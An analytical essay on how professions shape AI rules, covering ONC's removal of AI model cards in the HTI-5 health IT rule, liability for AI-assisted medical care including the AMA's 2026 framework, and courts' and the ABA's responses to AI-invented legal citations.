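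The remaining reason was political. President Trump's January 2025 order on AI required agencies to review their actions under President Biden's October 2023 order, and to change or withdraw any that conflicted with the new policy of promoting American AI. ONC acknowledged it had first proposed the cards more than six months before Biden's order, but said the cards and the order shared many aims. ONC therefore had a reason to reconsider the cards, but it still had to judge whether they hindered the new policy.

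### Whose costs ONC counted

ONC estimated that HTI-5 as proposed would save software developers $1.53 billion. This was the present value of all savings from 2027 onward, discounted at 7% a year. ONC expected no costs beyond the time people would spend reading the proposal. The estimate left out what hospitals would spend to gather information that a model card would have included.

The final rule would save $108.1 million a year, according to Pennic, and the United States has about 6,000 hospitals. If losing the cards made the average hospital spend an extra $18,000 a year on checking, which is only part of one employee's salary, that would cancel out roughly all the savings from the rule. The cards account for only some of those savings, so a smaller sum would make dropping them a net loss. But many hospitals would never have checked their tools and so would spend nothing extra, though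 their patients might be worse off.

ONC also said it did not expect its changes to alter how developers build their products. If that is true of the cards, vendors will keep supplying them, hospitals will lose little, and the savings would have to come from testing and paperwork. If vendors stop supplying the cards, they will save more, partly by passing work to their customers.

### What commenters wanted

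A large majority of comments on this part of HTI-5 opposed removing the cards, according to Nonalgorithmic, which cites the final rule. Some pointed out that the cards' main readers had always been the hospital teams that buy AI tools and oversee their safety, not bedside clinicians.

HHS also asked for ideas on speeding up the use of AI in clinical care, in a separate docket. The request came out six days before the HTI-5 proposal and closed four days before comments on HTI-5 were due. Several replies asked the department to support model cards. ONC had helped issue the request, so it was collecting these replies while proposing to end the model card requirement.

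The table compares what five groups had asked for, in these dockets and elsewhere, with what they got from the final rule.

| Group | What it had asked for | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| Medical Group Management Association | Continued disclosure about AI tools | The federal requirement ended |
| American Academy of Family Physicians | A label for AI tools and a national registry | The nearest existing equivalent to a label ended, and there is no registry |
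| American Medical Association (AMA) | Disclosure by records vendors, and no new liability for physicians whose algorithms discriminate | The vendors' duty ended, but physicians' duties on discrimination remain |
| American Hospital Association | Attention to the transparency rules for certified software as liability questions develop | Those rules no longer include AI model cards |
| Electronic Health Record Association | Relief from AI duties that bound only certified software, and changes to parts of the HTI-5 proposal | The AI duties ended, and ONC dropped or postponed some of the proposals it disliked |

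ONC defended the decision shown in the AMA's row partly by saying that the FDA's rules and a federal rule against discrimination in health care cover the safety of algorithms. Many predictive tools in records software fall outside FDA review, which leaves only the discrimination rule. That rule requires hospitals and doctors who receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce the risk of discrimination from the tools they use, but it generally places no duty on the company that built the tool.

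To comply, a hospital needs to know whether a tool uses race or sex as an input and how well it works for different groups of patients. The cards disclosed such facts. Without the cards, the hospital has the same duty but less information, which is close to the opposite of what the AMA wanted.

Other groups that commented on HTI-5 had their own reasons to care about the cards. The American College of Radiology (2026) represents more than 40,000 physicians and medical physicists. Its voluntary programme asks radiology departments to test algorithms on their own patients, and they need the vendor's figures to compare their results with. AHIMA (2026), the association of health information managers, has over 61,000 members, who look after the records from which many of these tools draw their data. The American Association for Justice (2026) represents trial lawyers. If a tool harmed a patient,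 a lawyer could use the known risks listed on its card as evidence of what the vendor knew at the time. This may help injured patients, but it also gives vendors a reason to dislike the cards besides the time they take to prepare.

### The final rule

ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the final version of HTI-5, came out on October 26. ONC removed 14 criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed to remove, and revised seven, which left 39 unchanged instead of 19. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, describes this as a significant retreat from the overhaul ONC first proposed. The proposal would have removed 13 privacy and security criteria, including those on encryption, audit logs and multi-factor authentication. According to Pennic, ONC kept the basic privacy and security requirements, along with those on usability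 and quality management.

ONC also postponed its proposed changes to the rules on "information blocking", which stop records companies, hospitals and others from unreasonably withholding health data. The proposal would have stated explicitly that these rules cover access by automated systems, including AI that acts on its own, and narrowed or removed some of the exceptions that let companies refuse requests. Both changes could have helped makers of rival AI tools get data from the big records systems.

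The HTI-5 final rule still removed the requirement for model cards, along with the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. Those changes take effect on December 28, 2026, so the cards will have been compulsory for just under two years. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) and ONC's own summary, *HTI-5 Final Rule*, both present the rule as an attempt to free developers from regulatory burdens.

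The estimated savings rose slightly, from $1.53 billion to $1.55 billion, even though ONC dropped 20 of the removals it had proposed. ONC may have updated its prices or methods, but most likely those 20 criteria cost developers very little and most of the savings came from the changes ONC kept. If removing the model cards accounted for a large part of the savings, keeping the cards would have lowered the estimate far more than keeping the encryption criteria did.

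According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC responded to the commenters by acknowledging the value of transparency but said that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care and that the burden of complying discouraged investment. The point about clinicians doesn't answer the commenters who had said that purchasing and safety teams were the real readers. ONC could have answered them better by surveying those teams, or by asking vendors how many hospitals had requested a card before buying a tool.

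### What hospitals can do instead

Hospitals can still ask for the same information. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 facts into purchase contracts and asking for them again each time the vendor updates the model. This would suit a large hospital system about to sign a contract worth many millions of dollars. A small practice usually has to accept the vendor's standard terms, and if it already uses the software, it can't withhold a purchase to get the information.

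The cards were also standardised, which made it easier to compare products. If each hospital writes its own questions, vendors will have to answer many slightly different lists. This could cost vendors more than the cards did, and they might then agree on a common format of their own. A voluntary format would save everyone work, but vendors could leave out embarrassing results.

Hospitals will also be responsible for monitoring AI tools after release. Nonalgorithmic uses Medicare's WISeR pilot, in which companies use AI to help decide whether to approve treatments, as an example of what good records can reveal. According to documents that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit, the AI in Texas approved 62% of requests, and human reviewers raised the approval rate to 84%. The reviewers therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. In the pilot's first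 three months, Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six companies.

No model card would have contained the 58%, because that figure depends on what happened after the system went into use. A card could have shown who funded a tool and how it performed in tests, but a hospital must count for itself how often its staff have to overrule it. ONC's decision most hurts hospitals that would have compared their own counts with the vendor's figures.

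### Influence or agreement

The software makers welcomed the final rule. The EHR Association (2026) was pleased that ONC had adopted recommendations that it and others had made "both before and during the rulemaking process". It also mentioned proposals that ONC had dropped after the association raised concerns, and thanked ONC for postponing the information-blocking changes. Clinical groups had mostly wanted to keep AI disclosures, but they lost. This outcome alone does not show that vendors got their way because they had more influence.

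A group can get the rule it wants because the agency already wanted the same thing. Tran and colleagues cite Carpenter's warning that a match between a rule and one group's preferences does not by itself establish capture. One way to separate influence from agreement is to compare the final rule with the proposal. If the final rule is closer to the group's position, the group may have influenced it. If the agency kept its original position, the comments probably made no difference.

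| Issue | What ONC proposed | What commenters wanted | What ONC did | Sign that comments had influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model cards | Remove them | Most wanted to keep them | Removed them | None |
| Other certification criteria | Remove 34 | Vendors objected to some of the proposals | Removed 14 | Yes, perhaps partly from vendors |
| Information blocking | Tighten the rules | Vendors objected | Postponed the changes | Yes, probably from vendors |

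By this test, the best evidence of vendors' influence is that ONC postponed the information-blocking changes, which it wanted and vendors opposed. The evidence is only moderate, because other groups may also have objected and ONC could still adopt the changes later. ONC also kept 20 criteria, which shows that an agency under orders to deregulate can still back down.

The test misses any influence that came before the proposal. ONC relied on the association's April 2025 letter for its claim about clinicians' lack of time and for the fairness argument. In January, before the association wrote, the Trump administration had ordered agencies to cut regulation, so ONC would probably have removed something whatever vendors said. But those orders don't explain why ONC gave up the cards and kept the usability criteria. The letter probably helped put the cards on the list of requirements to remove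 and gave ONC reasons to defend its choice. The change of president probably mattered more than the letter or the comments, because the same office had adopted the cards under Biden with the same legal powers.

### Whether comments usually change rules

Early research found little evidence that businesses had disproportionate influence through comments, according to Tran and colleagues. Jason and Susan Webb Yackee challenged this in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), which covered almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules. They found that agencies tended to change their rules the way business commenters wanted, but not the way other groups wanted. The effect was stronger when businesses sent a larger share of the comments.

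HTI-5 fits this finding only in part. Vendors did well, but most commenters on the model cards opposed them, so vendors can't have won by sending more letters. Businesses were also on both sides, since many hospitals and medical practices are businesses. A finding that business has influence doesn't show whether AI vendors have more of it than their customers.

Love studied 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies frequently cited comments that they went on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping control of the policy.

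The two-thirds figure is not a failure rate for commenters, because an agency may cite a comment that agrees with its proposal and so calls for no change. In the other third, the comments may not have caused the changes. Still, ONC's treatment of the model cards is a good example of Love's pattern, since ONC acknowledged the objections, answered them and kept its decision.

The US Supreme Court held in 2009 that an agency that reverses its own policy needs good reasons but doesn't have to prove that the new policy is better. The agency must explain itself in more detail when it contradicts its earlier findings of fact. The ruling may be why ONC stated in the proposal that its earlier assumption about the value of the cards had been wrong.

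Comments that contain data seem more likely to influence a rule. In a survey of 115 former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency, which Tran and colleagues also cite, respondents valued data and technical recommendations. Studies of mass campaigns, by contrast, have found little measurable influence. ONC had effectively told commenters what data it lacked when it wrote that it knew of no case in which a card had led anyone to remove a bad algorithm. A hospital that had turned down a tool because of its card could have written to say so, with the date and the reason. Nonalgorithmic mentions commenters' argument about who reads the cards but no such example. An example might not have changed ONC's mind, but it would have been much harder to dismiss than a general defence of transparency.

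Users might have had more influence if they had written earlier, because ONC reviewed the replies to three federal requests for ideas about deregulation and health technology before it drafted HTI-5. Some commenters asked for more regulation, and others wanted insurers and other health software to meet the same data standards as health records companies. ONC replied that suggestions for new regulation were outside the scope of a deregulatory rule, though it might consider them later.

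## Who should be liable when AI-assisted care goes wrong

Hospitals and doctors will still have to answer for how they use AI tools after the model card requirement ends. If a tool contributes to a patient's injury, a court has to decide who pays, mostly under law that is older than the tools. Physicians ranked clear liability frameworks first among the regulatory actions that would increase their trust in AI, and in autumn 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) set out the framework it wants.

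### Malpractice and the standard of care

A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice has to prove that the doctor fell short of the standard of care and that this caused an injury. The standard of care is what a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would have done in the same situation. Expert witnesses, usually other doctors, tell the jury what the standard required. A doctor who met it isn't liable for a bad result, whether or not they used software.

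In 2019 three law professors, Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen, worked out in the medical journal JAMA what this means for a doctor who gets advice from AI. The table simplifies their reasoning. In it, a doctor who rejects the advice gives the other treatment.

| What the AI recommends | Is it right for this patient? | Doctor follows it | Doctor rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual treatment | Yes | Not liable | Liable if the patient is harmed |
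| The usual treatment | No | Not liable, even if the patient is harmed | Not liable |
| An unusual treatment | Yes | Not liable | Not liable, even if the patient is harmed |
| An unusual treatment | No | Liable if the patient is harmed | Not liable |

Doctors are liable only when they depart from the usual treatment and the patient is harmed. The legally safest way to use AI is therefore to confirm what the doctor would have done anyway. AI is most valuable when it is right and usual practice is wrong, but in those cases a doctor has no legal reason to follow its advice.

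That would change if consulting AI became part of the standard of care. Gerke told Medical Economics (2025) that it isn't yet but may be soon, and that guidance from medical societies can help shape the standard. A society's published advice on when to rely on AI may become evidence in future trials, so societies may influence liability without a bill or comment letter. They also have an obvious reason to write advice that their members can easily follow. The JAMA article also urged physicians to learn when an algorithm applies and how much confidence to place in it, as Ridley reports in *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*.

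### Suing the company

Product liability lets an injured person sue the maker of a defective product. If the product left the factory with a flaw, the maker can be liable however careful it was. If the complaint is about the design or the warnings, the injured person usually has to show that the maker could reasonably have done better. Courts have often treated software as a service or as information, to which these rules may not apply, but some are changing their approach. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead against the maker of the Character.AI chatbot. In *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026), Martin Hilbert, who studies algorithms at the University of California, Davis, says that courts around the country are holding companies responsible for what their AI does.

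The US Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that patients generally can't sue under state law over the safety of a device that passed the FDA's strictest review. Most AI devices reach the market by a quicker route that gives their makers much less protection from such lawsuits, and many AI tools need no FDA review.

Makers of prescription drugs and devices can also rely on the learned-intermediary doctrine. A drug company normally has to warn the doctor about a drug's risks, and the doctor decides what to tell the patient. If the company's warning was adequate, the patient can't sue it for failing to warn. The doctrine would help an AI vendor that had told its users about a tool's weaknesses, but it fits badly when a hospital committee read the warning and the doctor who used the tool never saw it.

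Vendors can also protect themselves by contract. A licence may state that the software only informs the doctor's decisions. It may also include an indemnification clause, in which one side promises to cover the other's losses. If a hospital has made this promise to its vendor and a patient wins a case against the vendor, the hospital would end up paying.

### The heart-screening case in Alabama

Joshua Sampson, who was 29, went to a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, in August 2015 because his father had died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic had licensed a screening programme from a company called HeartWise. According to the state supreme court's 2023 opinion in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (Justia), clinic staff ran up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise in Texas. HeartWise's staff entered them into software that labelled each result normal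 or abnormal. The software followed set protocols, so it was much simpler than current medical AI.

The report labelled Sampson's heart ultrasound normal. One of the clinic's doctors later testified that he believed the images never went to HeartWise and that nobody interpreted them before Sampson died. Sampson's mother testified that the clinic's nurse practitioner in effect gave him a clean bill of health. He collapsed and died 17 days after that appointment, and an autopsy found an inherited heart muscle disease. His widow, Alicia, sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors.

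Bettelheim writes that the developer escaped liability because its licence left final decisions to the doctors. The court did use the licence to decide that HeartWise had to enter the data correctly and supply accurate protocols, while the doctors had to interpret the scans and make the diagnosis. But Alicia Sampson had not alleged that the data or protocols were wrong, or that HeartWise had designed the programme negligently. Her own cardiology expert blamed the clinic, testifying that the programme suited people in their fifties and that Sampson should never have gone through it. The ruling doesn't settle what would happen if a patient could show that the software itself was faulty.

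HeartWise won in part, but the court let a fraud claim against it go ahead because there was substantial evidence that Sampson had relied on its marketing. Its brochure promised that its assessment "eliminates months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis", while the company told the court that it offered screening, not diagnosis. A vendor whose licence assigns every decision to the doctor can still face a fraud claim if it promises patients more. The court also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors on a procedural ground, without deciding whether they had been careless.

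Part of the court's reasoning would fit newer tools poorly. The court said that Alicia Sampson's complaints were about medical care, which Alabama's malpractice statute governs, and she had conceded that the statute did not apply to HeartWise. That makes sense for a company that sorts measurements. But if software proposes a diagnosis and the diagnosis is wrong, the malpractice statute could fail to cover the company responsible for it.

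A year later the same court considered the case of a patient who had died after a contaminated infusion. Her husband could bring product liability claims against the hospital, but he had to show that the hospital had breached the standard of care, according to Bloomberg Law's *Product, Warranty Claims Reinstated Against Alabama Hospital* (2024). An Alabama patient who claimed that a hospital's AI was a defective product would probably have to show the same.

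### What the AMA asked for

On October 29, 2026, the AMA published a framework that divides liability among physicians, developers and health systems, and criticises vendors' indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). The AMA argues that patients are safe only if everyone is accountable for their own part (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). Two weeks later it adopted a policy that would do more for physicians. Bettelheim describes the policy's main clauses.

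The AMA wants federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. The patient would have a claim against the manufacturer or vendor instead of a malpractice claim against the physician. The AMA's example is a system that uses incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis to make a plausible recommendation that the physician may be unable to verify.

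The law's effect would depend on what "as intended" means. If it means following the vendor's instructions, and those tell clinicians to verify every output, a doctor who skipped the check would not be protected, and the law would add little to what careful doctors already have. If a legislature took the phrase to mean using the tool for the purpose it was sold for, a doctor who signed an AI-written note without reading it would be protected. On Sampson's facts, the clinic's doctors might have lost the protection because they gave the tests to the wrong kind of patient, or kept it because HeartWise's brochure promised so much.

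Hospitals, health systems, insurers and technology vendors should be liable if they require the use of a particular AI product and it causes a harmful error. The AMA has held this view for years. Under its 2019 policy, quoted by Nashville Medical News, whoever issues a mandate "must be assigned all applicable liability".

The 2019 policy also contained a more general principle, that liability should encourage harm prevention by whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and act on them. That is sometimes the doctor, but the 2026 clause on intended use no longer allows for this when a doctor stays within the instructions.

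AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. The rest of the policy depends on the insurance, because most practising doctors have malpractice cover, while a start-up may have little money to pay a judgment. If the law removed the doctor from the lawsuit and an uninsured company went bankrupt, the patient would get nothing.

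The disclosure clause could work against doctors. Under the learned-intermediary doctrine, a vendor that discloses a weakness has a better defence, because the doctor knew about it. The AMA's request therefore makes most sense as a package, with the first clause protecting doctors from liability for what they learn through the third. That package could be the worst outcome for patients, since the vendor could say it had warned the doctor and the doctor could say they had used the tool as intended. A legislature that adopted it would need to stop vendors from using such a warning as a complete defence.

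### Medical boards and the other interested parties

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) gave nearly the opposite answer in its 2024 guidance, which makes physicians who choose to use AI responsible for how they respond to its advice, so following that advice is no excuse. Physicians should be able to justify following a recommendation, even if the patient does well, and should record why they depart from one. Because the guidance depends on physicians' choices, it is harder to apply to AI that works almost unsupervised, which is the subject of the FSMB's new workgroup.

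Both positions can become law, since the FSMB writes about discipline and the AMA mostly about lawsuits. A doctor could be safe from a damages claim and still lose a licence over the same error. But patients' lawyers can offer professional guidance as evidence of the standard of care, so the FSMB's guidance could also count against doctors in court. State medical boards don't pay damages or defend claims, which may make it easier for them to be strict.

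Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring AI performance, because flaws in "black box" systems can be hard to find, according to Bettelheim. The AMA agrees. Hospitals have less reason to like the clause on required tools, which would make them liable for their own purchasing decisions. The AAMC, which represents teaching hospitals, has proposed dividing the fault.

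Device makers have the most to lose from the AMA's policy. Their association, AdvaMed, has urged the FDA to keep its current methods for evaluating generative AI devices and to avoid monitoring duties that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. This request about regulation also bears on liability, because a company that monitors less will have fewer records of its product's faults for a patient's lawyer to find.

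The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in Congress in June 2025, would favour AI developers more openly. It would protect them from many civil claims when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their products, if the developers publish model cards and technical specifications. The professionals would remain responsible for their advice. The AMA also wants developers to disclose information about their products, but it wants them to be liable as well.

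Malpractice insurers profit if fewer claims reach doctors and nurses, but they can't wait for a statute. *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a set of slides hosted by the nurses' malpractice insurer NSO, treats liability mainly as something to negotiate. It advises buyers to use their bargaining power to get indemnification from the developer, proof that the developer carries adequate insurance, information for monitoring the tool, and an agreement that the disclaimers in its terms of use won't apply. Small practices usually have to accept the vendor's standard terms, so they would gain most from a law.

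Patients' lawyers usually want to be able to sue everyone involved. Their national association, the American Association for Justice, has opposed limits on malpractice suits for decades, and the AMA's first clause would be another limit. They also have a practical objection to it. US injury lawyers usually work for a share of the award, and a case about a model's design needs expensive experts. If the experts cost $200,000, hardly any lawyer will take a case worth $150,000. The NSO slides list a case's attractiveness to such a lawyer and the ease of proving negligence among the factors that determine a tool's legal risk. So a patient with a small claim might find a lawyer to sue a doctor but nobody to sue a software company.

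### Who can catch the error most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. The AMA's 2019 principle is close to this. Applying this idea to three kinds of error shows where moving liability to vendors would strengthen or weaken oversight. The figures are invented.

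The first error is a hidden flaw in the model, like the one that made Epic's original sepsis alert miss two-thirds of cases. Suppose 500 hospitals use a tool with such a flaw, and the vendor could find it with a $2 million test on pooled records. Each hospital could find it alone for $40,000, but that would cost $20 million across all 500. An individual doctor couldn't find it no matter how much they spent. The vendor should clearly be liable here, and doctors are right to object to paying.

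Liability only motivates the vendor if patients sue, though. Suppose the flaw does $10 million of harm a year. A vendor that expects to pay for one injury in ten would pay $1 million a year, so it saves money in the first year by not running the test. The test would pay for itself within a year only if the vendor expected to pay for more than a fifth of the harm. Most patients will never learn that an alert failed to fire, so a liability rule needs to be combined with required testing, monitoring or disclosure. Vendor liability also does little about flaws that appear at only one site, such as a slow laboratory that delays the newer sepsis model's scores.

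The doctor could have caught the second error in a minute. An AI scribe writes that a patient agreed to stop taking a blood thinner, when the patient agreed to keep taking it. The doctor was in the room and can correct the line while reading the note, but the vendor would have to pay someone to listen to the whole visit, which might take 15 minutes. Since the doctor can catch the error much more easily, a law that excused the doctor would weaken oversight because, as in the earlier example, a doctor who bears little of the loss from an unchecked note has less reason to check it.

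Doctors will miss some of these errors even if they are liable for them, because people tend to accept a machine's output even when they have reason not to. The vendor can make checking easier by marking doubtful passages or linking each sentence to the recording, and it will have more reason to do so if it pays part of the damages. Most states already let juries divide fault between defendants. A jury could give the doctor most of the blame for the blood thinner and the vendor some of it, whereas under the AMA's first clause a doctor who had used the scribe as intended would not be liable at all.

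The third error comes from a tool that the hospital required. Only the hospital can test the tool before buying it, compare it with others and turn it off, so it should bear more of the liability than a doctor who had no say. This would often make little difference to patients of employed doctors, because employers are already liable for their employees' negligence at work. But it matters to the doctor's career, because insurers must report malpractice payments made on a doctor's behalf to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database that hospitals consult when they appoint staff. A payment made only on the hospital's behalf does not go on the doctor's record.

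The AMA's 2019 wording, which gives the mandating organisation all applicable liability, goes too far. When a required scribe gets the blood thinner wrong, the doctor can still correct it in a minute. A better rule would make the hospital liable for errors that its staff couldn't reasonably catch at the pace it sets. This would also cover a hospital that never formally requires a scribe but shortens appointments on the assumption that everyone uses one. A rule based only on mandates would encourage hospitals to do this.

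### The federal duty on users of decision tools

The federal rule against discrimination in health care already puts a duty on professional users. It implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which covers health programmes that receive federal money. HHS issued the current version in 2024, and its section on decision tools took full effect in May 2025. Hospitals, clinics and most doctors in practice must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their patient care tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using each of those tools. The rule covers paper flowcharts as well as AI.

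The AMA objected to the first version, which HHS proposed in 2022. Its AI principles call that version a "sweeping liability proposal" and say that the association sent detailed comments against the section. The objection had some force, because few doctors can tell how an algorithm treats different groups of patients. HHS kept the section but asked only for "reasonable efforts". HHS said that in judging those efforts it may consider an organisation's size and resources, whether it used the tool as the developer intended and what the developer had told it. Doctors therefore got a softer duty than the one first proposed, but not the removal they wanted. The intended-use factor resembles the AMA's 2026 clause, but in the federal rule it is one factor among several and not a complete defence.

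Calabresi's test supports only half of this duty. The vendor already knows which inputs its model uses, so it could identify them more cheaply than any user, but the hospital is better placed to reduce the risk once a tool is in use, because it decides which patients the tool covers and what staff do with the scores. Without the model cards, users will have to secure the list of inputs in their contracts or rely on vendors to volunteer it.

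The section on decision tools is still in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the 2024 rule's provisions on gender identity but left this section in place, and ONC was still citing the rule a year later. However, an April 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing bans on unintentional discrimination, the kind a badly chosen input is most likely to cause. A hospital that ignored the duty would be breaking the law but for now would run little risk of a federal penalty.

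## Lawyers and the rules on AI in legal work

Lawyers write most of their own AI rules, whereas doctors have to persuade health officials and legislators to write the ones they want. Most states base their conduct codes for lawyers on the model rules of the American Bar Association (ABA), and disciplinary bodies staffed largely by lawyers enforce those codes. Judges decide what lawyers must check before filing a document, and nearly all of those judges once practised law. No separate agency like the FDA is involved, and AI vendors have less at stake in a rule on court filings than in one on medical devices. If professionals who control their own rules put convenience before oversight, this should be clearest in law.

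Judges have one interest that practising lawyers don't share. They have to read what lawyers file, so an unchecked brief wastes their time.

### Invented citations

The best-known case began when Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury. Mata's lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and stood by the citations after the airline's lawyers could not find the decisions. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two of the lawyers and their firm $5,000. The judge wrote that lawyers may use reliable AI tools, but that existing rules make them responsible for the accuracy of their filings. Willison (2025), a programmer, had expected the publicity to keep other lawyers from making the same mistake, but later called that assumption naive.

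*AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the Paris law lecturer Charlotin, covers rulings from around the world in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material that AI made up. It records ten invented decisions in the Mata filings. The database held about 712 rulings in late December 2025, roughly 90% of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Charlotin's count had reached 1,398 by May 8, 2026. By October 10 it was 2,184, of which 1,492 came from the United States, according to the legal AI company Vaquill (2026).

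That is about five new cases a day in both periods of 2026, up from an average of fewer than two a day in 2025. The pace may have levelled off, but Charlotin adds cases when they come to light, which can be long after the ruling.

In the 50 most recent entries in the May copy, the person at fault was someone without a lawyer in 28 cases and a lawyer in 18. The rest included a judge, an arbitrator, and a Georgia case that involved both a prosecutor and a judge. Nine of the 18 entries involving lawyers list a payment, ranging from $1,000 to $17,200 with a median of $2,500. None of the people without lawyers had to pay anything, and most received a warning.

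Some penalties are much heavier. A New York lawyer whose false citations had already led to case-ending sanctions must pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered the citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer who had been dishonest about citing four invented cases. The citations were only part of the reason, since the lawyer had also neglected clients and owed more than $647,000 in court judgments.

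These cases come to light partly because invented citations are easy to catch. The opposing lawyer has a strong reason to look them up, and the judge's staff probably will too. Patients have no one in a similar role to check their clinical notes.

### The Fifth Circuit's certificate

The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a rule on AI in November 2023, five months after the Mata fine. People who file briefs there already certify that the document meets requirements such as the length limit. The *Notice of Proposed Amendment to 5TH CIR. R. 32.3* would have required them to certify also either that they had used no generative AI in drafting the document, or that a human had checked all the AI-generated text for accuracy, including its citations and legal analysis, and approved it. The requirement would also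 have covered people filing without lawyers, and filers who made a false statement would have risked sanctions.

Signing would have taken a few seconds for a lawyer who had already checked the brief. The rule would not have added another reviewer, so it would have improved oversight only by reminding filers to check and by making a signature on an unchecked brief a false statement to the court.

More than a dozen lawyers, joined by a federal judge in Texas, commented that the Fifth Circuit's AI rule was unnecessary or ambiguous, or that it could discourage beneficial uses of AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit AI Rule Criticized as Unnecessary, Ambiguous* (2024). The commenters ranged from individual practitioners to the Institute for Justice (2024), a public-interest firm with more than 40 lawyers that regularly brings constitutional cases before the Fifth Circuit.

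The complaint that the rule was ambiguous had some merit, because word processors and legal research services were adding generative features and a lawyer might not know whether a brief was free of AI. The complaint that the rule was unnecessary was based on lawyers' existing duties. In federal trial courts, for example, anyone who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law, and can face sanctions if they have not.

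In June 2024 the Fifth Circuit dropped its proposed rule on generative AI certification, saying it had considered the comments and the use of AI in legal practice (King & Spalding, 2024). The comments had been largely negative, according to a Reuters report cited in eDiscovery Today's *No Generative AI Certification Rule for 5th Circuit* (2024). The judges reminded lawyers that "I used AI" would not excuse misconduct. The lawyer Losey (2024) agreed in *Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals Decides Not To Adopt Its Proposed Rule*, and had recently given lawyers a training course with a title close to the judges' warning.

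The court proposed a rule, the people it would bind objected, and the court dropped it. This is stronger evidence of professional influence than anything in the fight over model cards, judged by how much the outcome differed from the proposal. The judges may also have changed their minds for other reasons, since one of the critics was a fellow federal judge.

### Whether existing duties are enough

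The lawyers were right that the certificate would have created no new duty to check citations. But the later record casts doubt on whether existing duties make people check, which seems to weaken the lawyers' argument. Charlotin's database covered only a few dozen cases when the court dropped its rule. Two of its April 2026 entries, five days apart, come from the Fifth Circuit itself.

The rise doesn't prove that the certificate would have worked, because many more people now use AI to write legal documents and judges look for invented cases. A better test would compare the number of invented citations per thousand filings in courts that require a certificate with the number in similar courts that don't.

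Sanctions alone may not be enough to make lawyers check their citations. Suppose, with hypothetical figures, that a brief has 20 citations and that a lawyer whose time is worth $300 an hour needs a minute to look up each one, so checking costs $100. Suppose also that one unchecked brief in 50 contains a fake case, and that someone notices 80% of the time. A lawyer who doesn't check then has a 1.6% chance of getting caught, so checking pays for itself only if the penalty is above $6,250. At the median payment of $2,500, the expected loss is $40. Only three of the nine payments in the May sample were above $6,250.

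Lawyers who are fined also face embarrassment, angry clients and the risk of discipline. Lawyers who bill by the hour can charge the client for checking AI output, so the incentive to check is weakest for those on fixed or contingent fees. Even with these other pressures, fines of this size are a poor way to change the habits of lawyers in a hurry.

The argument that existing duties are enough is weakest for people without lawyers. They have no law licence to lose, and many have probably never heard that a chatbot can invent a court decision. A statement about AI on a form they must sign might be their first warning. Both Fifth Circuit entries concern people who represented themselves. Such people rarely follow court rulemaking notices, so the comments came mostly from filers who least needed the warning.

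According to Law360's *Law Scholars Hope 5th Circuit Decision Deters More AI Rules*, some legal scholars feared that judges' AI orders would put more barriers in front of people without lawyers and discourage lawyers from using the technology. A plainly worded certificate would be a small barrier for people without lawyers, but a rule requiring them to prove how they had used AI could be a large one.

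### Ethics opinions, state rules and judges' orders

A few weeks after the Fifth Circuit dropped its rule, the ABA's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, its first on generative AI. The opinion applies the existing model conduct rules to AI:

- Lawyers must understand a tool's abilities and limits reasonably well, and check its output as closely as the tool and the task require.
- They need the client's informed consent before they put confidential information into a tool that learns from what users enter. A standard clause in the contract with the client isn't enough.
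- They must tell the client about their use of AI in some situations, such as when the client asks or when the output will influence an important decision.
- Supervising lawyers must set clear policies on AI for their firms.
- A lawyer who bills by the hour may charge only for the time actually spent.

The billing rule costs lawyers the most. If a lawyer charges $300 an hour and AI cuts the time for drafting a document from three hours to 15 minutes, the lawyer may bill $75 for the drafting, plus the time spent on review, instead of $900. A profession that put its own income first would have left this rule out. But the rule follows from an older one against billing for hours not worked, and a firm can avoid the loss by charging a reasonable flat fee.

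ABA opinions don't bind anyone until a state authority adopts the same view. A Texas ethics committee essentially did so in February 2025. Under the Illinois Supreme Court's policy, in force since January 2025, courts should not discourage AI use or require lawyers to disclose it in their filings.

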